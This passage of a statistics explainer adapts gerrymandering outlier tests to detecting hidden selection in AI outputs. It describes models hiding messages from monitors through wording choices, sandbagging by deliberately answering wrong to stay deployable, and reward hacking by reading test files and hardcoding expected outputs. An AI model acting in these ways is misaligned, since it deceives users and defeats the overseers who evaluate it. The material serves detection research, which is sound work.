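# Local-perturbation outlier tests for hidden selection in AI outputs

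## What a local outlier test is, and the three AI problems it might address

A local outlier test is a statistical method for judging whether somebody chose an object for a particular purpose. The tester makes a long series of small random changes to the object and scores every version on the same scale. If the original scores higher than almost all the altered versions, it is unlikely to be typical of its kind. Mathematicians developed the method to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Text and code from AI systems raise a similar suspicion, because a reader usually cannot tell from one finished output which aims shaped it.

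### The Pennsylvania map

In 2012, Republican candidates won 48.77% of the votes for Pennsylvania's seats in the US House of Representatives and Democrats won 50.20%, yet the state elected 13 Republicans and 5 Democrats. The imbalance alone is weak evidence that the map was rigged, because Democratic voters cluster in cities, and in some states this may reduce the number of seats the party wins even when nobody has rigged the map. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2017) therefore compares Pennsylvania's map with other possible maps of the state.

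They began with the enacted map, which divided roughly 9,000 precincts among 18 districts. At each step, their program randomly picked a precinct on a district boundary and moved it into a neighbouring district. Every district had to stay in one piece, without holes or a badly contorted shape, and district populations had to stay equal to within 2%. If a move broke any of these rules, the program left the map unchanged for that step. Each run lasted 2⁴⁰ steps, a little over a trillion.

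The program gave every map two scores, both based on the 2012 presidential vote. One was the variance of the Democratic share across the 18 districts, which rises when a map packs one party's voters into a few places. The other was the amount by which the average Democratic share exceeded the median share. In a closely divided state, a large gap means that Democrats need well over half the votes to win half the seats. (The paper reverses both signs and looks for low values, which makes no difference to the mathematics.)

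The law doesn't precisely define a compact district, so the authors repeated the walk under four versions of the compactness rule. The p-values below measure how surprising each result would be for an innocent map.

| Compactness rule | p-value, variance score | p-value, mean-minus-median score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total perimeter of all districts | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit on the sum of the districts' contortion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
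| Limit on the sum of squared contortion | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit on each district separately | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The paper's main text gives the top of this range as 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, but its supplementary table goes up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The smallest value also looks slightly too small, since by the paper's formula a walk of 2⁴⁰ steps cannot yield much less than 10⁻⁶. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion. In the run that produced the smallest value, the enacted map had a higher variance than all of the trillion maps that followed it.

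Pegden used the method in court. In his 2017 expert report, *Pennsylvania’s Congressional districting is an outlier*, he found that the enacted map had more partisan bias than roughly 99.999999% of the maps on such a walk.

### What the numbers mean

Every p-value is calculated under a null hypothesis, the explanation the tester hopes to rule out. In Pennsylvania, the null hypothesis was that the enacted map was drawn at random from all valid maps, each equally likely. The reference distribution is the distribution the object would have come from if nobody had selected it, which in this case gives every valid map the same probability. Selection means choosing an object because it does well on some objective, so that it is no longer a typical draw.

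A p-value is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. If no map were gerrymandered, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ or less would turn up on average at most once in 100,000 tests. The probability that the Pennsylvania map was not gerrymandered also depends on how common gerrymandering was to begin with, so a p-value that small does not mean the probability was 1 in 100,000.

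A test's power is the probability that it flags an object that somebody did select. This is separate from its false alarm rate, since a test that never flags anything raises no false alarms but has no power. Power depends heavily on the test score, the number that the tester computes for each version. Chikina and colleagues decided against using the number of seats each party would win, because many precincts must move before a seat changes hands, whereas the variance shifts with almost every move. Under three of the four compactness rules, the walk met no map as extreme as the original on the variance score after the first 64 steps. On the mean-minus-median score, it took about two million steps to reach that point.

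The textbook way to get a p-value would be to draw a fair sample of valid maps and see where the enacted one ranks. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, gives the general recipe. With M alternatives (the altered or regenerated versions used for comparison), the p-value is

p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high as the original) / (M + 1).

If none of 999 alternatives scores as high as the original, p is 1/1000. The formula is valid when the original and its alternatives are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Each is then equally likely to hold any rank.

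Nobody knows how to draw such a sample of maps. There are far too many valid maps to list, and a walk among them may take impossibly long to spread out. After 2⁴⁰ steps of the Pennsylvania walk, several districts were still roughly where they had started. Nobody had proved that the walk could reach every valid map.

Chikina and colleagues avoided the need for a sample by using a property of the walk itself. Their walk is a reversible chain, a random process of small changes that looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards if it starts from its stationary distribution (the distribution that its steps leave unchanged). Moving a precinct from district A to district B is exactly as likely as moving it back. To make this hold for every map, they added idle steps in which nothing moves. If the enacted map was a random draw from the stationary distribution, every later map on the walk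 is too, and the whole walk would look the same in either direction. A typical map is unlikely to sit at a peak from which the score falls whichever way the walk goes, because a long path has room for only a few such peaks.

An object is an ε-outlier if its score is in the most extreme fraction ε of a list containing it and its alternatives. "Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing" proves that, for a walk of any fixed length, a random draw from the reference distribution is an ε-outlier with probability at most √(2ε). The square root weakens the test, so a map in the most extreme millionth of its list gets a p-value of only about 0.0014. Because the test is local, the tester doesn't need to know what distant maps look like, but the walk also doesn't estimate how many seats each party would win under a typical map. Critics have pointed out that a map can stand out among its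 neighbours even when its overall partisan balance is ordinary.

### Hidden choice in AI outputs

A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce many different answers. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a given answer is a typical draw or was selected to serve a hidden objective, meaning an aim that influenced which output was produced and that the reader was not told about.

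The simplest model of such a choice is best-of-N selection, which means drawing N outputs and releasing the one that scores highest on the objective. Developers do this openly to improve quality. One experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) drew four answers to each question and returned the one that a correctness detector rated highest. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers among the four, the detector chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A cruder selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length, chose a right one 35 times. Selection for one property can thus look much like selection for another, so a test that detects a choice may reveal little about its motive.

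Best-of-N selection also makes the test's power easy to calculate in the ideal case, where the tester knows the objective and can draw fresh outputs from the reference distribution. The best of 16 draws lands in the top 5% of ordinary outputs with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. A tester who flags everything in the top 5% would therefore miss about 44% of such selections and wrongly flag 5% of unselected outputs.

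**Steganography** is the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one. In the standard illustration, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, see early signs of this ability in current language models. They give the hypothetical example of a reasoning trace (the working that a model writes out before it answers) that contains encoded hints for passing difficult software tests. A model can hide a message through selection because most things can be said in many ways. If it has sixteen equally good wordings of a summary, its choice of wording can point a partner to one of sixteen items. The alternatives are the other fifteen wordings, and the objective is for the partner to decode the right item.

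In **sandbagging**, a model selects wrong or weak answers, out of all those it could give, to get a low score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) uses the word for a model concealing its true capabilities, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that instruction, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

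**Reward hacking** means collecting a reward without doing the work that the reward stands for. Developers train coding models largely on rewards that a computer can check. In the usual setup, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the model receives a software project and a description of a fault, and passing a hidden set of tests counts as fixing it. Some models pass the tests without solving the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens the file of test cases and writes code to return the expected outputs instead of computing them. The user receives one of the many programs the model could have written, favored because it passes the tests. The user may know about the tests but isn't told that the model passed them without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers models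 now a year or more old, found that exploit rates varied widely, from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).

Best-of-N selection fits some of these problems better than others. It describes the summary with sixteen wordings quite well. But a sandbagging or reward-hacking model may never draw several answers and compare them, because training or instructions have already shifted its whole output distribution toward the objective. Its single output is then a typical draw from that shifted distribution.

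### What the test would need

A test with a proven error rate is most attractive where other methods have failed. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest in which one team built five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the second team identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models. Taylor and colleagues say that with so few models they can offer no statistical guarantees. A valid p-value would at least have limited the false positives.

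A local outlier test needs a reference distribution, a way to make alternatives and a test score. In Pennsylvania, the districting rules determined the reference distribution, moving precincts between districts produced the alternatives, and the voting records provided a natural candidate for the test score. An AI output doesn't come with any of these.

The reference distribution is the hardest to find. Anwar and colleagues point out that defining what innocent reasoning traces look like is circular, because it requires already knowing which traces are innocent. Normal reasoning also differs from model to model, so using another model's reasoning as the standard may not work. Fresh answers from the suspect model are a flawed reference too. If the model sandbags every time, they will be as weak as the original answer, which will then not stand out.

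Making alternatives is easier, since researchers have already built suitable random walks over text for other purposes. To generate better answers, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) repeatedly keeps the start of an answer, has a language model regenerate the rest, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that determines the long-run distribution. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) changes one sentence at a time within set limits on quality and meaning, much as the Pennsylvania program moved precincts within the districting rules. It also proves that the resulting random walk is reversible.

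A tester who suspects sandbagging can use the number of wrong answers as the test score, but choosing a score is harder for a suspected hidden message because the tester does not know the code.

Nobody appears to have published an application of the Pennsylvania test to AI outputs. Howes's survey of uses for this family of tests covers exam-scoring models, gerrymandering and a problem in conditional independence. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas, 2026) extends a closely related method and applies it to galaxy velocities.

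The most similar method in AI research is a detector of machine-written text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) made about a hundred slightly altered copies of a passage by masking short spans and letting a second model fill the gaps, then checked whether the suspected source model gave the original a higher probability than it gave the copies on average. For fake news from a model with 20 billion parameters, the method had a 0.95 chance of ranking a machine-written article above a human one, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. The procedure closely resembles a local outlier test, but it is meant to detect who wrote a text, not whether anyone selected it, and its threshold has no proven limit on false alarms.

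Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used a different method to detect sandbagging. They made small random changes to a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than to its outputs. Models that were sandbagging often performed considerably better after the changes.

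## What the theorems guarantee

The theorems behind local outlier tests cap the false alarm rate. The proofs don't rely on any facts about electoral maps, so the same caps apply to a paragraph or a computer program, provided that the tester can run a suitable random walk on it. For a p-value of 0.01, the test design that Chikina and colleagues used in Pennsylvania needs a walk through about 20,000 versions of the object, while two designs from 1989 need 100.

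### The single-path theorem

The 2017 theorem applies to a reversible chain with stationary distribution π, where every state (every version of the object that the chain can visit) has a score. The starting state X₀ is drawn from π, and the chain runs for k steps, with k chosen beforehand, producing a path of k + 1 states. The probability that at most ε(k + 1) of these states, counting X₀ itself, score at least as high as X₀ is then at most √(2ε).

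The score can be any function, because only the ranking matters. The chain need not even connect every state to every other.

The proof is easiest to follow when X₀ scores strictly higher than every other state on the path. Here r is the probability of this event, and r(σ) is the same probability when the chain starts from state σ.

1. *Reversal.* Suppose that σ sits somewhere in the middle of a path, at position j. Because the chain is reversible, the stretch from σ back to the beginning has the same distribution as a walk that sets out from σ for j steps.
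2. *Independence.* Once the state at position j is known, the stretches before and after it are independent. σ has the top score on the whole path exactly when it has the top score on both stretches, so the two probabilities multiply. Neither stretch is longer than k steps, and staying on top is easier over fewer steps, so each probability is at least r(σ). Their product is at least r(σ)².
3. *Cauchy-Schwarz.* Now average over all σ drawn from π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. Every position on the path therefore holds the top score with probability at least r².
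4. *Counting.* Only one position can hold a strict top score, so the k + 1 probabilities add up to at most 1. Hence (k + 1)r² ≤ 1, and r ≤ 1/√(k + 1).

The general case allows up to ℓ other states to match or beat X₀. If at most ℓ states do so on each side of σ, at most 2ℓ do so on the whole path. No more than 2ℓ + 1 positions can hold a state that at most 2ℓ others match or beat, so r ≤ √((2ℓ + 1)/(k + 1)). This bound is slightly below √(2ε) when ℓ + 1 = ε(k + 1). In the Pennsylvania run where the enacted map outscored all 2⁴⁰ later maps, it gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ from √(2ε).

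### Why the square root is necessary

The positions on a path can be far from equally likely to hold the top score, as in a one-dimensional random walk. If they were always equally likely, X₀ would hold the top score with probability 1/(k + 1) and no square root would be needed.

In one example, N points around a circle are numbered from 0 to N − 1, and each point's score is its number. A walk starts at a random point, X₀, and takes k steps, each moving one place up or down with equal probability. If N is much larger than k, the walk almost never crosses the jump between N − 1 and 0. X₀ then has the strict top score only if the first step goes down and the walk never returns to X₀. For even k, this has probability C(k, k/2)/2ᵏ⁺¹, where C(k, k/2) is the binomial coefficient, or about 1/√(2πk).

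With 98 steps, that comes to 4.0%. A tester who reported p ≈ 0.01 whenever the original ranked first among 99 states would raise four times as many false alarms as that p-value implies. With 10,000 steps, the original ranks first about 0.4% of the time, forty times as often as it would if every state were equally likely to rank first. The theorem's sharper formula gives a bound of 1%, only about 2.5 times the actual rate. Chikina and colleagues left open whether the constant could be improved, but no general theorem for a single path can remove the square root.

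The problem is that the original is always at one end of the path, and a wandering walk tends to have its extremes near its ends. In Howes's terms, the states on the path each have the right distribution but are not exchangeable, because reordering them would separate close neighbours.

### Two designs from 1989

The statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford had already solved this problem in a 1989 paper, which Chikina, Frieze and Pegden did not know about when they published their theorem. In *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests* (2019), Chikina, Frieze and colleagues acknowledge the earlier paper and prove again that both of its tests are valid.

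The serial test puts the original at a random place on a path. The tester draws a whole number ξ from 0 to k, all equally likely, and runs the chain from the original twice, once for ξ steps and once for k − ξ steps. The two runs, joined at the original, form a single path of k + 1 states. Because the chain is reversible, this path is distributed under the null hypothesis like an ordinary path with the original at position ξ. The positions may have very unequal chances of holding the top score, but those chances add up to at most 1. The original is equally likely to occupy any position, so its chance of holding the top score is the average of these chances, which is at most 1/(k + 1). The same argument for the top ε(k + 1) places shows that, under the null hypothesis, the original is an ε-outlier with probability at most ε.

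In the parallel test, the tester runs the chain for L steps from the original to reach a hub, then runs M independent branches of L steps each from the hub. The original is compared with the M endpoints, but not with the hub. Under the null hypothesis, reversibility implies that, given the hub, the original is distributed like the endpoint of one more independent branch. The original and the endpoints are therefore exchangeable, so the ordinary rank formula gives a valid p-value.

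These two tests don't strictly require a reversible chain. Howes describes how a tester can use a non-reversible chain by also running its reversal, the process that undoes its steps with the right probabilities.

The guarantee fails without the step back to the hub. Suppose a chain always jumps between two equally large groups of states, A and B, and every state in A outscores every state in B. A tester makes 99 one-step alterations directly from the original. Half the time, an unselected original is in A and all 99 alternatives are in B, so p appears to be 0.01. With 9,999 alternatives, the apparent p-value falls to 0.0001, but the false alarm rate is still one half. With the step back, an original in A leads to a hub in B and from there to alternatives in A, so the comparison is fair. DetectGPT makes its altered copies directly from the original passage, so the passage's rank among them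 would not be a valid p-value either.

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with four random numbers. The score is the sum of the first two, and the original order is compared with two rearrangements. Both rearrangements swap the first pair with the second, so they have the same score, and the original beats them both half the time. In a fair list of three, the original should come first no more than a third of the time. After a random step back is added, it comes first one time in six.

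According to Howes, the serial and parallel tests need about the same total computation: M + 1 evaluations of the score and roughly ML steps of the chain, where L is the number of steps between neighbouring versions in the serial test. Every alternative in the parallel test is 2L steps from the original, while the average distance in the serial test is (M + 2)L/3, or about 34L when M = 99. The parallel test can make up for its shorter distances if the tester has many processors, because the branches run at the same time and L can be much larger. The 2019 paper also describes a "star-split" test that divides long serial runs among several processors and keeps the bound at ε.

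### A fixed middle, and the price of a p-value

The serial test's random split is hard to explain to a court. The 2019 paper offers a version without the split, in which the tester runs two independent paths of k steps each from the original. If the original is innocent, the probability that it is an ε-outlier among all 2k + 1 states is below 2ε.

The original is now in the middle of a path of 2k steps. If it has the strict top score there, it also has the top score in every run of k + 1 consecutive states that includes it. There are k + 1 such runs, and the original occupies a different position in each. The chances of having the strict top score at each of those positions add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(k + 1). The chance of topping the whole path is no larger than that. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced below 3/2 in general, because with one step in each direction on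 the two-group chain described above, the original beats both neighbours half the time.

The table gives the number of states, including the original, that each design needs if the original outscores everything else.

| Design | Bound | States for p = 0.01 | States for p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | √(2ε) | 20,000 | 200 million |
| Two equal paths | 2ε | 200 | 20,000 |
| Serial test | ε | 100 | 10,000 |
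| Parallel test | ε | 100 | 10,000 |

The sharper single-path formula halves the first row, which doesn't change the overall comparison. The table counts scored states rather than steps of the chain. With L = 50, a parallel test with 99 alternatives takes 5,000 steps, including the 50 steps back, but scores only 100 states.

A trillion steps were feasible in Pennsylvania because moving a precinct takes a computer almost no time. Even 20,000 steps is a lot when a language model has to rewrite some text at each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports results for chains on text with 2, 5 and 10 steps.

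Combining several independent objects can produce extreme p-values in far fewer steps. North Carolina's courts required the state to district certain groups of counties separately, so the 2019 paper includes a theorem for objects made of independent parts. Suppose a tester has ten answers that would be independent under the null hypothesis and runs a nine-step serial test on each. Each answer then has ten versions, including the original, so there are 10¹⁰ ways to pick one version of each. The tester scores a combination by adding up the scores of its ten answers, and under the theorem can use all 10¹⁰ combinations as the comparison list. If the original combination alone has the highest total, the p-value is 10⁻¹⁰ after only 90 steps. The tester can often find the original's rank from tallies of the scores, without listing every combination.

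### Separating how unusual from how sure

A p-value from any of these tests depends on both how unusual the object is and how much the random steps happened to reveal. Repeating the test does not by itself separate the two. If ten runs from the same original each give p = 0.04, the tester cannot multiply the ten values, because an output produced without hidden selection that happens to be at a local peak will look extreme every time.

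The 2019 paper deals with this by defining an (ε, α)-outlier. Every object has a fixed probability of being an ε-outlier on a random path of k steps. An (ε, α)-outlier is an object whose probability is among the largest fraction α, with objects weighted by the reference distribution. With paths of a billion steps, for example, a (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵)-outlier is more likely than all but one in 100,000 objects to land in the top millionth of its own path.

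The null hypothesis also changes, to the claim that the object is not an (ε, α)-outlier. Under this hypothesis, a single path flags the object with probability at most √(2ε/α). To see why, let q be the probability that the object is an ε-outlier on one path. Two independent paths both flag it with probability q², and whenever they do, it is also an ε-outlier on the two paths joined together. By the two-path theorem, the average of this squared probability over the reference distribution is at most 2ε. Under the null hypothesis, at least a fraction α of all objects have a single-path probability of at least q, so the average is at least αq². Therefore q² ≤ 2ε/α.

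For a given object the paths are independent, so multiplication is now legitimate. All m paths flag an object that is not an (ε, α)-outlier with probability at most

(2ε/α)^(m/2).

With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, each path has at most a 0.2 chance of flagging such an object, and the chance that all ten paths flag it is at most 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. The binomial version of the theorem also covers agreement that isn't unanimous. For example, the probability of at least eight flags out of ten is at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁵.

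The 10⁻⁷ figure is strong evidence that the output is among the 5% that most readily stand out from their surroundings, but it is not a p-value for hidden selection, because up to one innocent output in twenty is also in that group. For a random draw from the reference distribution, the probability of ten unanimous flags is at most α + (2ε/α)^(m/2), and this bound is still about 0.05. Strong evidence of selection also requires a small α, and therefore longer paths. With ε = 10⁻⁶, α = 0.001 and ten unanimous paths, the second term is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the total is 0.001, but each path must have at least a million states.

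The tester cannot validly try many pairs of ε and α on the same paths and report the most impressive result. The tester can avoid this problem by setting ε to the largest value that any of the m paths produced and applying the formula for unanimous flags.

### E-values

Ordinary p-values require the tester to fix the procedure in advance, while e-values allow more freedom. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, interpret it as the wealth of someone who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α. An e-value of 20 therefore justifies rejection at the 5% level, and 100 at the 1% level.

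Dombowsky and colleagues construct e-values from the parallel test. For non-negative scores, the formula is

e = (M + 1) × score of the original / total score of the original and its M alternatives.

The e-value is the original's score divided by the average score on the list. If the items are exchangeable, each has an expected share of 1/(M + 1) of the total score, so the expected e-value is 1 (or less, if all the scores can be zero).

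Unlike the p-value, the e-value depends on how far the original's score exceeds the alternatives' scores. If 99 alternatives average 1 and the original scores 5, the e-value is only 4.8, even if the original ranks first and p = 0.01. For the e-value to reach 20, the original must score about 25 times the alternatives' average.

When both hypotheses are fully specified, the best choice for a tester who wants large e-values is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the output is under the suspected selection than under the reference distribution. For best-of-N selection with a continuous score, the ratio is N × uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the share of ordinary outputs that score lower, so it can never exceed N. One output chosen from 16 therefore gives a ratio of at most 16, below the 20 needed at the 5% level. The typical (geometric mean) ratio is about 6.3 per selected output,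 so multiplying the ratios for two outputs would typically give about 39.

Multiplying e-values is valid for independent outputs, even if the tester decides whether to continue after seeing each result. Someone who tests outputs with no hidden selection one after another and stops at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 can have a 92% chance of a false alarm within 50 outputs. For the same outputs, the running product of e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Dombowsky and colleagues also let the tester risk only part of the running product on each new output, so that one very low score doesn't wipe it out.

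Results from several hubs for the same original are not independent, but the tester can still average their e-values without a correction. Ramdas and colleagues point out that an average of valid p-values must be doubled to be valid.

An e-value also offers some protection to a tester who picks the significance level after seeing the result. For a level α fixed in advance, a valid test has an error rate of at most α, so the ratio of the error rate to α is at most 1. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) shows that if α depends on the data, the average of this ratio still cannot exceed 1 when the tester rejects at e ≥ 1/α. With ordinary p-values, the average can be infinite. A tester who always sets α equal to p and rejects has a ratio of 1/p, which has an infinite average if p is uniform between 0 and 1.

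For a single planned test with a fixed level, the flexibility of e-values is unnecessary and reduces power, so the rank-based p-value usually reaches significance more easily. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) similarly favours p-values in some rigid settings and e-values in more open-ended ones.

### When the reference distribution is slightly wrong

Every bound so far assumes that innocent originals come exactly from π. A corollary in the 2017 paper covers small departures from π. If innocent originals come from a distribution at total variation distance δ from π, the single-path bound rises from √(2ε) to √(2ε) + δ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event.

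The chain's steps use randomness that is independent of how the original arose, so they cannot increase the distance. The probability of any event on the path therefore rises by at most δ. For the same reason, the bounds for the serial, parallel and two-path tests each increase by δ.

No amount of computation removes the extra term δ. With δ = 0.02, a nominal p-value of 0.01 supports a p-value of only 0.03, and a nominal p-value of one in a million supports only about 0.02.

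For text, δ can grow quickly with length. If two language models' distributions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) never differ by more than 0.001 in total variation, the distance between their distributions for a 500-token text can still reach 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. This worst-case guarantee may therefore be useless for a test at the 1% level, even if the reference model imitates the suspect model very well token by token.

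Another remedy is to test against a short list of possible reference distributions. Howes describes running the test for each one and reporting the largest p-value, and Dombowsky and colleagues do the same with the smallest e-value. Both methods are valid if one of the listed distributions is right, but neither rejects if the original looks ordinary under even one of them.

### Power on long runs

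The theorems promise less about objects that somebody did select. Chikina and colleagues proved one general result about power in 2017. Suppose that a random draw from the reference distribution scores at least as high as the original with probability at most ε. On a path of k steps, the original then comes out as a 2ε-outlier with probability at least

1 − (1 + εk/(10τ)) × (1/√π_min) × exp(−ε²k/(20τ)).

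Here τ is the relaxation time, which measures how slowly the chain's state becomes independent of its starting point, and π_min is the probability of the rarest state. The exponential term eventually dominates the others, so on a long enough path the test is almost certain to flag the original if it is extreme in the whole reference distribution.

"Long enough" can be very long. If ε = 0.001, the relaxation time is 100 steps and the rarest state has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula requires about 265 billion steps to guarantee a 99% chance of success. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is not especially small for a paragraph of text. Much shorter runs may work in practice, as they did in Pennsylvania, but the theorem doesn't specify when they will.

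Even success on these terms can yield a disappointingly large p-value. An original in the top thousandth of the reference distribution becomes a 0.002-outlier, and its single-path p-value is √0.004, or about 0.063. The serial test's p-value for the same original settles at 0.001 or below as the path grows, provided that the chain connects all the states.

The parallel test doesn't have this property if L stays fixed, because adding branches doesn't move the alternatives further from the original. Howes gives a simple example in which the null hypothesis is that a number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0, but the true mean is 2. The ideal test at the 5% level detects this 64% of the time. By Howes's formula, a parallel test with very many branches detects it 53% of the time if the correlation between the original and the hub is 0.5, and only 22% of the time if it is 0.9. The test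 therefore loses most of its power if the chain changes too little at each step.

Slow chains can also change which objects a test flags. In another of Howes's examples, the reference distribution covers the numbers 1 to 100 and has two equal humps, centred on 25 and 75. High numbers count as suspicious. A standard test with fresh draws flags only values near the top of the upper hump. A chain that moves one place at a time rarely crosses between the humps, so a test that uses it compares each number only with others in the same hump. In 2,500 simulated draws, the parallel test flagged 4.6%, within the promised 5%, but about half of these came from the lower hump, where a number such as 40 is extreme even though it is ordinary for the whole distribution. This helps if selection tends to leave outputs on local peaks, but it produces misleading flags if the tester cares only about globally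 extreme scores.

### What the tester must settle beforehand

The theorems' most important assumptions are about the reference distribution. The chain must leave it unchanged, and innocent originals must come from it, at least to within a small δ. The single-path and two-path theorems also need the chain to be reversible. A tester can check reversibility mathematically, but whether innocent originals come from the reference distribution is an empirical question.

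The test score must not depend on what the tester noticed in the original. Any text has some odd feature, and a score invented to measure that feature will make the text look extreme. The Pennsylvania map was already known when the tests began, so Chikina and colleagues kept to standard measures, such as the gap between mean and median, which people had used to assess districting long before the map existed. They note that a tester who tries several scores must correct for the number tried. The simplest correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by that number.

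The number of steps, L, must also be fixed before the test, because a tester who watches the p-value during a walk and stops when it looks good has in effect run many tests. Howes says that trial runs to choose L are fine as long as they don't use the original. Since the steps are random, a second run will usually give a somewhat different p-value, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the tester repeats the test and keeps the lower one.

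## Setting the neutral comparison and generating the alternatives

The theorems take the reference distribution as given, but someone who suspects hidden selection in an AI output has to choose it. That choice determines which kinds of selection the test can detect.

### Four reference distributions

| Reference distribution | What it can reveal | What it misses | Innocent reasons for a small p-value |
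|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sampling distribution | A choice among finished outputs | Objectives in the weights or the prompt | The tester used different sampling settings |
| A trusted second model | Objectives in the suspect model's weights, as well as later choices | Objectives that both models share | The models differ in style or ability |
| The same model without a suspect instruction | The effect of that instruction | Objectives in the weights | The instruction had harmless side effects |
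| All outputs that meet stated conditions | A preference for some valid outputs over others | Selection of a feature that the conditions fix | Innocent outputs don't follow the assumed weighting |

To sample from the model's own distribution, the tester sends it the same prompt again with the same settings. Suppose a company's software draws sixteen answers and releases the one that most favours the company's product. Fresh answers will usually favour the product less, so the released one will tend to stand out. But if the company trained the model to favour the product, every fresh answer will favour it too. The original is no more likely than the others to rank first, and a test at the 5% level flags it at most 5% of the time. The same is true if the model compares several wordings in its reasoning before writing one down, because it repeats that comparison for every alternative.

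Comparison with a trusted second model can reveal a trained-in objective that the second model doesn't share, but it also picks up every other difference between the two models. If the suspect model writes longer sentences, any score that rises with sentence length will give its innocent outputs small p-values. The null hypothesis is that the trusted model wrote the output, which the tester already knows is false.

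If the tester knows the suspect instruction, removing it isolates its effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a suitable test for batches of answers. The tester draws k answers with the instruction and k without it, then compares how similar in meaning the answers are within one group with how similar they are between the two groups. A program repeatedly shuffles the 2k answers into two new groups and recalculates the difference between these similarities. If the instruction has no effect, the answers are exchangeable, so the rank of the real difference among the shuffled ones gives a valid p-value. The program must shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that involve the same answer are correlated.

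This test detects only differences that the similarity measure captures. For example, a measure that compares only meaning would miss a message hidden in the choice between synonyms. A small p-value also doesn't show that the instruction had a hidden purpose, since harmless instructions, such as a request for brevity, change answers too. The tester can reduce this problem by replacing the suspect instruction with a harmless one of similar form instead of deleting it.

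The set of all valid outputs is closest to the Pennsylvania design, but giving every valid output equal weight works badly for text. Mitchell and colleagues found that even without any selection, ordinary samples from a language model tend to have a higher probability under that model than slightly altered copies do. An unselected output would therefore look extreme on almost any score related to fluency when compared with equally weighted strings. A more sensible reference distribution weights each valid output in proportion to its probability under a language model.

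### An exact test with a fixed beginning

A tester who can sample directly from the reference model does not need a random walk. The following test appears not to have been published as a way to detect hidden selection, but its validity follows from how language models generate text.

1. Before looking at the output, the tester chooses where to cut it, for example after the 50th token. Everything before the cut is the prefix.
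2. Under the null hypothesis, the model drew the output one token at a time, each from a distribution that depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far. Given the prefix, the observed ending is therefore a random draw from the model's distribution over endings.
3. The tester has the model continue the same prefix M times, independently.
4. Given the prefix, the observed ending and the M fresh endings are M + 1 independent draws from one distribution. They are exchangeable, so the ordinary rank formula gives a valid p-value.

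Since this holds for every prefix, it also holds on average over prefixes. The test score can depend on the whole text, because all M + 1 versions share the same beginning. If the prefix is empty, the procedure compares the text with entirely fresh outputs.

The position of the cut must depend only on the text before it. "After 50 tokens" and "after the first paragraph" are acceptable rules, but "at the midpoint" is not, because the midpoint reveals how long the original ending is. Suppose innocent lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 tokens, the beginning gives no clue to the length, and shorter outputs score higher. With a midpoint cut and many alternatives, a test at the 5% level would flag about 9.5% of innocent outputs.

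Ninety-nine fresh endings are enough for a p-value of 0.01, compared with about 20,000 states for the √(2ε) test. Chikina and colleagues needed that test because nobody could sample maps directly or knew how long a random walk would take to spread out (the mixing problem). A language model is a sampling algorithm, so anyone who can run the right model avoids the mixing problem.

The tester needs the right model version, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions from the developer) and the original sampling settings. The most important setting is usually the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the alternatives are normally identical and the test has no power.

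### Alternatives that must meet conditions

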